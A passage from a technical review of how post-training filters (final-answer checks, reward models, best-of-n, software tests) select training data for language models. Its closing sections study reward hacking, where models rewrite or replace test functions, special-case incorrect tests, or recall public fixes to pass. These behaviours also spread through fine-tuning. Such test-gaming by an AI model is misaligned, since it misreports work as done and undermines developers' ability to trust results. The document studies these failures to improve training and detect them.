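| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

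RAFT++ corrects for samples that an earlier version of the model generated, and limits the size of each update. It nearly matched GRPO without training on any wrong answers. It improved faster than GRPO at first, but the model's entropy fell quickly, which left less variety in its attempts, and GRPO eventually overtook RAFT++.

Like the filter, the benchmarks check only final answers, so they don't measure whether the reasoning improved. For a developer who needs only right answers, the filter's signal is close to the intended one, so this limitation may not matter.

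Some evidence suggests that filtering by final answer is too strict. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that had right answers. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, and the one trained on the filtered set scored 43.3%. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. The paper attributes the difference to useful reasoning in the failed attempts, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results. But the full set was also more than twice as large and had more long attempts at hard problems. A fairer test would use sets of equal size and difficulty. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so the gap on AIME is two problems.

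*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions, even those with wrong final answers, could improve it more than training on correct solutions written by people. The researchers' explanation is that text from a language model is closer to what the weaker model would write itself. Paraphrasing the human solutions in a more model-like style also raised scores, which supports this explanation. The final answer can therefore be a poor basis for keeping or discarding a solution.

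### Filtering on the reasoning

A developer who wants sound reasoning needs a signal that measures it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school math problems. The two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting correct steps required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with right final answers, their best results lowered the share with reasoning errors from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

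Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against a rubric for each problem. They trained one Qwen3 model on this score and another on final answers alone. On AIME 2024, the rubric-trained model produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on final answers. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, possibly because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

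The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of those solutions were sound. It had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train the reward model, so the trained model might have learned to meet Gemini's criteria in particular. This is less of a concern because Mang and colleagues found that Gemini's judgments agreed well with those of human experts and did not favor the rubric-trained model. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, even a low rate of mistaken approvals could inflate both results.

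Son and colleagues used a method that needed fewer resources. They gave each right answer a bonus based on how closely its reasoning resembled that of the other rollouts in its group, in meaning and shared words. Of 100 right answers, 18 were spurious, compared with 32 under plain GRPO. The effect on accuracy was less certain. The main run gained 6.0 points over GRPO, but the average gain over three random seeds was 1.7 points for that model and 1.4 for a larger one, about the size of the variation between seeds.

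These two experiments changed the reward in reinforcement learning, so neither directly tests a stricter filter for rejection sampling. They suggest that training on a reasoning signal makes reasoning sounder, with a less predictable effect on accuracy. A filter's results would also depend on how well its signal identifies sound reasoning. Son and colleagues compared the most and least typical right answers to 126 problems and found that 22% of the most typical were spurious, against 35% of the least typical. A filter that kept only typical reasoning would still admit many flawed solutions and drop many sound but unusual ones.

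Automatic judges also make many mistakes. Mang and colleagues measured how well three methods detected flawed solutions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Their rubric model reached 0.69, a small language model with a list of common flaws reached about 0.55, and a process reward model, which grades individual steps, reached about 0.38.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes a simpler safeguard. Besides checking answers, the developers favored questions on which the sampled answers agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the model hadn't just guessed. In the five-option example, agreement would be low. If the model solved the question soundly 70% of the time and guessed otherwise, 76% of its samples would be right, and 92% of those would be sound. The safeguard therefore works against random guesses, but it favors questions the model already handles well. It also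 doesn't detect a shortcut that gives the same right answer every time.

Requiring every step to be correct could also be a mistake, because a model may need to see how to recover from an error. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trained agents to analyze data, removed trajectories whose final answers got a low score from a language-model judge. But it kept a small fraction with failed attempts or local mistakes, provided that the agent recovered and reached an acceptable answer. This filter tests whether errors remain unresolved, which is closer to what the agent was meant to learn.

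A sound explanation also doesn't prove that the model used it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, notes that written reasoning can omit the factors that produced the answer. A model might remember an answer and write a valid derivation for it. This could be harmless for teaching by imitation, since the derivation is still a good example, but it would mislead anyone trying to measure what the model can work out for itself.

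### Choosing the highest-scoring response

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no reference answer. Developers can instead rank responses with a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, the usual kind learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. If the responses score r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

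1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses, only the difference between their scores matters. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. If each training pair answers a single prompt, shifting all the scores for one prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged. One prompt's responses could therefore all score higher than another's without being any better. This is a problem for filters with a fixed threshold, such as AgentScope's reward filter, which defaults to 0.0. With these scores, such a filter may mostly select certain prompts instead of good responses.

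Best-of-n selection avoids this problem by comparing each response only with others to the same prompt. The trainer samples n responses and keeps only the highest-scoring one. It keeps one even if all n are bad, much as RAFT does when all the responses to a prompt are wrong and tie.

The benefit depends on how closely the score tracks true quality. Suppose that score S and quality Q are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation r. Then

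Q = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E

where E is a standard normal variable independent of S. Selecting the highest S says nothing about E, whose expected value stays at 0. The expected quality of the selected response is therefore

r · mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. For n = 16, mₙ is about 1.77. A perfect score would select a response 1.77 standard deviations above average, but a score with a correlation of 0.5 selects one only 0.88 above average. That is about as good as choosing the best of three responses by true quality. The selected response still has an expected score of 1.77, so the scores of the kept data make it look twice as good as it is.

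Changing the kind of reward model won't necessarily help with flawed reasoning. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a response will end in the right answer. Lambert notes that its training doesn't capture reasoning errors, so it is likely to miss many of the flaws that a final-answer check misses. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to select the best of up to 256 mathematics solutions, and there was still a gap between the share with right answers and the share with sound solutions.

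### When the highest scores mislead

Under the normal model, a larger n always helps as long as the correlation is positive. In practice, the correlation can fail to hold among the highest scores, which are the ones best-of-n selects. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, few of which are likely to involve very unusual responses. If it overrates some rare kind of response, a larger n raises the chance of selecting one.

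Suppose that one response in 1,000 has a feature that the reward model badly overrates, so that it scores 5 although its quality is −2. All other responses follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.5. The overall correlation falls only slightly, to 0.48, so a routine test of the reward model might not reveal the problem. The expected quality of the selected response changes much more:

| Responses sampled | Selected by true quality | Selected by score, normal model | Selected by score, with rare overrated responses |
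| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.67 |

(The first column of results assumes no overrated responses.) With 1,000 samples, selection by score does worse than picking a response at random.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, showed this kind of rise and fall in experiments. They used one fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then selected responses by the proxy's score and measured the gold score. For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold score with

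R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary output. This divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and changed smoothly and predictably as proxy size increased. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also raised the gold score and then lowered it, but at larger divergences.

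*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this quantity increases by only about 40% over the 500-fold range tested. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but for the two larger ones √(log M) was clearly better.

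Their theory, which assumes normally distributed true rewards, gives an upper limit on the expected gain:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the permitted divergence, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further selection can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward. For best-of-n, this suggests increasing n roughly in proportion to pM. It is hard to get a specific n from this rule because p is an idealized quantity that developers can't readily measure.

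Both experiments measured the quality of selected responses without training a model to imitate them. In rejection sampling, those responses become the next model's training data, so rare errors can spread quickly. In the example with one overrated response in 1,000, best-of-64 selects an overrated response for about 6% of prompts. If the model imitated the selected data exactly, about 6% of its responses would be overrated. A second round of best-of-64 would then select one for 98% of prompts.

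## Code training: passing tests or working software

Mathematics checkers compare an answer with a reference answer. Many different programs can fix the same bug, so developers check software by running tests instead. A program can pass the tests and still be broken, or fail them even though it works.

### How tests become a reward and a filter

A typical software-engineering task comes from a resolved issue on GitHub, such as a bug report. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests from the original fix check the patch. Some failed before the fix and must now pass, and others already passed and must still pass. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

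The same results also determine what the model trains on. A task enters the pool if the human-written reference patch passes the tests and the unmodified code fails them. Developers may then filter the pool by pass rate. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), for instance, started with 11,636 programming problems and kept the roughly 3,300 that were neither too easy nor too hard for Qwen3-32B. During training, a group counts as mixed if some of its patches pass and others fail. In rejection sampling, the trainer keeps the trajectories whose patches pass.

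As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out, the entry check shows only that a patch can earn the reward. It doesn't show that every correct patch will, or that only correct patches will. A flawed test can therefore get through it and affect every later stage:

| Stage | Test too weak | Test too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry check | Task enters | Task enters |
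| Pass-rate filter | Task looks too easy | Task looks too hard |
| Zero-variance filter | All-wrong group can look mixed | All-right group can look mixed |
| Rejection sampling | Keeps broken patches | Drops working patches |

Partial credit complicates the third row. In *PaCoRe* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed worked much better on contest problems than an all-or-nothing reward. But suppose seven programs pass eight of ten tests and one passes nine. All eight programs are wrong, but a filter on the reward still keeps the group because their rewards differ, and GRPO reinforces the best program as strongly as it would a lone right answer. This is easier to defend than rewarding a short failure, since passing another test may be real progress, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

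### Broken programs that pass

Weak tests are an old problem in code training. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that generating more tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the false positive rate in its contest data from 62% to 4%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stronger tests to rescore 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository problems. The patches came from the 30 leading agents. A language model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. An earlier method, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the measured error rate depends heavily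 on how thorough the tests are.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect were wrong because the agent had added unnecessary, faulty changes to the program's behavior.

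Some rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the issue is a request for Django to supply a database password through an environment variable. The original test uses only text passwords, and 25 patches that passed it fail a new test that uses other types, such as integers. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so engineers might disagree about whether the new test is thorough or narrow.

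In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used a broader standard than tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing who had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that baseline, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

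Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the agents (the latest from September 2025) had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The size of the mismatch depends on what the training team wants. A team that wants code its colleagues would merge can't rely on tests to select it. If the team only wants working code, then code that passes the tests but is rejected for poor style isn't a false positive, and the relevant error rate is closer to the roughly one in five found with the stronger tests.

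### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of tests that can reject a patch even when it does everything the issue asks. A narrow test enforces one implementation. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that uses any other name fails. A wide test checks behavior the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

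OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide, and 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws. Three experts had already screened every problem when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024.

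OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, which a bad test would cause, so they were not a random sample. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the other 362 problems could contain more.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because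 of ambiguity or narrow tests.

The flagged tasks weren't a random sample either, and any flaws in the other 445 would raise the total. Weak tests are the most likely to be missing from the count, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and weak tests let incorrect attempts pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

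METR's maintainers seem to contradict the earlier audit. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. But with so few issues, the 95% confidence interval for that share extends to 19%. Weaker agents also fail many problems for ordinary reasons, so their failures are less evidence about the tests than o3's are.

### The same flaws in training sets

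SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are evaluation sets, so their flaws distort scores but do not directly affect training. But training sets use the same kind of issues and tests, and they usually get less scrutiny.

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks. Each task includes tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it. Two language models rated every assertion (individual check) in those tests. If either model flagged an assertion, coding agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The tests counted as flawed only if they rejected a patch that the reviewing models considered reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had flawed tests.

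Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing these verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions required something that neither the issue nor the code determined. All eight flagged assertions from tasks the model never solved were confirmed, but only 25 of 37 from tasks it sometimes solved were. The 55% figure may therefore be somewhat high.

Weak tests were also common. On the tasks that survived the audit, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 1,854 distinct passing patches. Of these, 26.1% were wrong, counting only those that two models judged incorrect and that were shown to break something that worked before. Another 37.3% remained undetermined.

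Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a different balance in three other training sets. Of 17,861 tasks that passed the usual entry check, 5,351 (30%) had tests that accepted a plausible wrong patch. Another 4,028 had tests that were too strict or tested the wrong thing, and 1,233 more had usable tests but issues that omitted a requirement. An agent wrote and ran trial patches to decide whether the tests matched the issue, so these figures also depend on a model's judgment of what the issue required.

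### One narrow test through a pipeline

Suppose a training task has the pylint flaw, and that all eight rollouts in a group fix the bug. Each passes only if it happens to call its function `get_annotation`. The chance of that determines what the filters do:

| Chance of using the hidden name | Groups kept by a zero-variance filter | Groups with a pass rate from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
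| 0.05 | 34% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 1% |

The model can fix the bug from the beginning, but its pass rate may be zero at first, so a difficulty filter removes the task as too hard. This loses a usable problem but doesn't teach the model anything false. If one rollout in 20 guesses the name the tests require, a third of the groups look mixed. When only one patch in a group passes, GRPO strongly reinforces it and discourages seven equally good ones. As the model learns the name, the pass rate approaches one half and the task looks ideal for training. Later nearly every rollout passes, and the filter drops the task as solved.

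Real tasks can have similar problems. One SWE-Gym task from the pandas library is to add a warning about an outdated kind of input. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight patches added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only that test. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two lucky patches got an advantage of +0.75 and the rest got −0.25.

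A task from the library moto included a test for a second feature that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 patches generated during training, 30 did what the issue asked and earned no reward. The only patch to earn a reward did more than the issue asked, so the update encouraged the model to exceed its instructions.

Besides guessing, a model can pass a narrow test by remembering the original fix, which is public and may have been in its earlier training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model connected the parameter to the Django release that introduced it. Training on such tests can reward a model for remembering a particular repository.

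### Why a pass-rate filter misses the harmful tasks

To measure how often narrow tests affected training, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 tasks from SWE-Gym and ran GRPO three times. Tests rejected correct patches in 57 of the 77 tasks the model had never solved beforehand (74%) and in 85 of the 435 it had sometimes solved (20%). A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the tasks with this flaw.

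But the 57 never-solved tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups with a gradient, while the 85 sometimes-solved tasks supplied 19.5%. The filter therefore keeps the flawed tasks that affect the model most and removes only those that barely affect it.

Some updates from flawed tasks are still right, because many of the failing patches were bad anyway. For 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, Zhang and colleagues could disable the faulty assertions and rerun the tests. Only 30% of the failed patches then passed, but 26 of the 49 groups with a gradient from these tasks contained at least one such patch. If these tasks are typical, about a tenth of all the groups with a gradient contained a patch that was penalized only for failing a faulty assertion.

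They also trained on sets of equal size and compared scores on two benchmarks, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

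Replacing the never-solved tasks produced the highest training reward of any set but no average gain over the original tasks. Auditing the tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a higher average score across both than every original run. The audited set also included hard tasks that the model could solve, so removing misleading updates may not account for all of the improvement.

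### More tests, and the errors they add

Tests added to strengthen a weak test suite can reject correct programs. The contest dataset released with AlphaCode is an early example. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution listed as correct fails the dataset's tests. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other problems have test inputs that were made by automatically altering existing ones and that break the problem's rules, for example by using zero where the problem promises a positive number.

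*CodeContests+* (2025) checks its tests against programs known to be correct or incorrect. With a quarter as many tests as the older dataset, it had over 80% more problems that met its accuracy standard, so more tests aren't necessarily better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a similar idea to repository tasks, using a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for each issue. Running a test on a single reference patch can't show that the test is too narrow, because it was probably written to fit that patch.

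Yu and colleagues took precautions against narrow tests, but manual inspection still found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of the 500 problems. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. Excluding those 53 problems would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

The evidence on whether stronger tests improve training is mixed. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks and trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. Their trainer also filtered out any task that all eight rollouts solved. By step 250, this filter had removed 40.9% of tasks with the old tests and 29.0% with the new ones, so the weaker tests probably caused it to remove tasks that the model hadn't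 mastered.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from their added tests (last two rows of the scores table), which covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Liu and colleagues, in contrast, chose a set of tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for every task. However, their result comes from single runs, and the benchmarks in both studies may also accept broken patches.

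### Clearer issues, held-out tests and model review

When a test is narrow, a developer can add the missing requirement to the issue. On another moto task, adding one sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But an added requirement can give away the solution, and only 184 of the 588 repairs that Zhang and colleagues attempted passed their checks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) instead labels tasks that have faults such as unstated names, so users can exclude those tasks or introduce them later with partial credit.

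A developer can also keep some tests out of the reward and use them to check what the filter selects. Zhang and colleagues did this by running their added tests on patches from models that had trained without them. On the tasks with added tests, about 19% of the patches that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This share stayed steady throughout training, so the models were not getting noticeably better or worse at avoiding these errors. Held-out tests can miss the same errors as the original ones, especially if both come from the same reference patch. They also stop being an independent check once a developer filters on them.

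Model review can catch faults that no existing test covers. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks whether tests permit equivalent solutions and has a model judge whether they enforce the requested behavior. For narrow tests, model review may work well without much extra tooling. In the SWE-Gym audit, two models' initial ratings matched the final verdict on 91% and 95% of tasks, though nobody has trained a model on tasks selected by such a rating alone.

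Reviewers agree less about whether a passing patch is correct. Of the 1,854 passing patches, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 705 incorrect and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 1,088 incorrect. Both models judged 656 of the same patches incorrect, and running code confirmed the fault in 484 of those. A filter that used only GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments would drop over twice as many patches as one that required both models to agree and running code to confirm the fault. The stricter filter would keep more working patches, but it would also keep broken ones whose faults are hard to demonstrate.

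## Filtering out reward hacking: clean episodes or a clean model

In reward hacking, the model earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by rewriting the tests so they always pass. A broken program can also pass weak tests by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a hack if it earns the proxy reward (the tests pass) but not the true reward (the solution is correct). An episode is one rollout, including anything the model does to files and tests.

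A model can hack more after training than before, even if the developer takes the natural step of labeling every hack and removing it from the training data. The labels describe what happened in each episode, but the developer cares about what the model will do after training.

### When removing the hacks is enough

Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two code files. The model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the tests or change the puzzle. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the researchers knew exactly which episodes were hacks.

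They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as in ordinary rejection sampling. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, so about 1.2% of the kept solutions were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them with GRPO, using a reward that still depended on the editable tests. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step, now hacked on 96% of puzzles. The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same training.

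When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the training episodes before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried.

### Hack-free data that increased hacking

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, got the opposite result. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. To pass the incorrect test, a program had to special-case it by returning the wrong value for that input. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. A language-model judge found special-casing in 28% of the solutions.

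To build a hack-free dataset, the researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected for solutions without special-casing, and filtered out any remaining hacks. They also searched the data by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 solutions.

"Perfect" here means only that the labels correctly identify special-casing. One of ten randomly chosen solutions published with the study is wrong, and the filter kept it because the error is an honest mistake rather than a hack. The solution is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for [0, 1], which is already sorted.

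Azarbal and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking. The other method, which they call re-contextualization, removed that encouragement from the prompt but left the solutions unchanged. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked less than before after standard training, but significantly more after re-contextualization.

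In the study, re-contextualized training on clean solutions also led to nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. This comparison is less striking than it sounds, as a reader of the study objected, because standard training keeps the prompt that asks for hacks, so the model may learn to hack mainly when a prompt asks for it.

Two checks make a labeling error an unlikely explanation. The dataset was small enough to inspect by hand, and the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Another reader suggested that the filter might remove the problems where the model is most inclined to hack, leaving ones where it talks about hacking but doesn't do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is a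 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten solutions are hacks and the filter removes the problem.

### What the clean solutions still taught

The filter tested only the final program, but the training data also included the model's reasoning. In the hack-free set, 50% of the reasoning traces mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% note that a test is wrong. One trace, for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, includes the option of adding a condition to work around the wrong test, but the final program is correct.

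When the prompt asks the model to pass the tests by any means, a model that reasons this way is merely following instructions. Training on the same text without that prompt teaches the model to consider hacking when nobody has asked it to. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that this effect outweighed what the model learned from the honest programs.

They also trained other OpenAI models on the solutions that GPT-4o-mini had written. After re-contextualized training, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. Every model hacked more after re-contextualized training than after standard training. One plausible explanation is that re-contextualized training introduces hacking into the reasoning of models where it was rare, while models whose reasoning already included it learn mostly from the solutions' honest endings.

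Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test, and Azarbal and colleagues agree that it would be valuable. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. The researchers also say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. But changing the prompt between generation and training is not unusual. STaR, for example, deletes its hints before training.

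### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contains no reference to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. A teacher model, told that it is obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. A filter that searches the data for references to cats would find nothing to remove.

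Researchers have seen the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, but it can also occur between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount v. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on input x with respect to its weights, so that J(x)v is approximately how much the teacher's outputs have changed. If the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by

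Δ = c · Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)v

where c is a small positive constant and the sum runs over the training inputs. The overlap between the two changes is

v · Δ = c · Σ |J(x)v|²

This can't be negative, so the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. If v came from a training step toward loving cats, then to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on number sequences can't make the student love cats less.

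The argument doesn't determine how far the student moves, and it covers only small changes and a student that matches the teacher's full outputs. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has the same weights as the student, so v is zero and the calculation doesn't strictly apply. The argument also doesn't cover a filter that picks among the teacher's answers, because the kept answers no longer represent what the teacher would usually write. The GPT-4o-mini experiment used both a prompted teacher and such a filter, so the argument doesn't cover it.

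Some evidence suggests that the weights are the carrier. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of the teacher and student, which increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They infer that structures in the weights with no semantic content play a crucial role. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests a narrower cause: LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The risk may therefore depend on how a developer fine-tunes.

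Subliminal learning could explain part of the increase in hacking that Azarbal and colleagues saw. The increase was largest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the data. But it also appeared in other models, and much of the data includes explicit discussion of tests, so the researchers rule out a purely subliminal explanation.

### Screening or penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning

A trainer that can identify hacks during reinforcement learning can either discard them or lower their reward. Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO. A flaw in the environment let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. Without any remedy, the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

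With perfect labels, the hacking rate under screening was 0.9% and rising slowly, while a penalty kept it at about zero. Screening excluded hacks from the group before the trainer computed advantages. The penalty canceled the reward for correctness, so a hack received no more reward than an ordinary wrong answer.

Wong and colleagues expected perfect labels to eliminate hacking under both methods. They noticed that the model increasingly replaced the test function under screening, even when its solution was correct. Such a solution passes the real tests, so it isn't a hack and the filter keeps it.

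A selection effect may have contributed. Suppose that half of a group of 16 rollouts replace the tests, and that half of the programs are right whether or not they do so:

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage with screening | Advantage with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces tests, program right | 4 | +0.71 | +1 |
| Replaces tests, program wrong (a hack) | 4 | Removed | −1 |
| Leaves tests alone, program right | 4 | +0.71 | +1 |
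| Leaves tests alone, program wrong | 4 | −1.41 | −1 |

With screening, the rollouts that replaced the tests have an average advantage of +0.71, compared with −0.35 for those that didn't. Screening removes every rollout that replaced the tests and failed, so the update reinforces replacing them. With the penalty, both averages are zero. A more accurate hack label wouldn't remove the bias from screening, but a label for any attempt to replace the tests would.

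The bias did little damage in these runs. A hacking rate of 0.9% is small, and both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, which surprised Wong and colleagues. Penalties also worked well in the puzzle experiments, where they reduced hacking without stopping the model from improving at the real task.

### Hacking that spreads to other behavior

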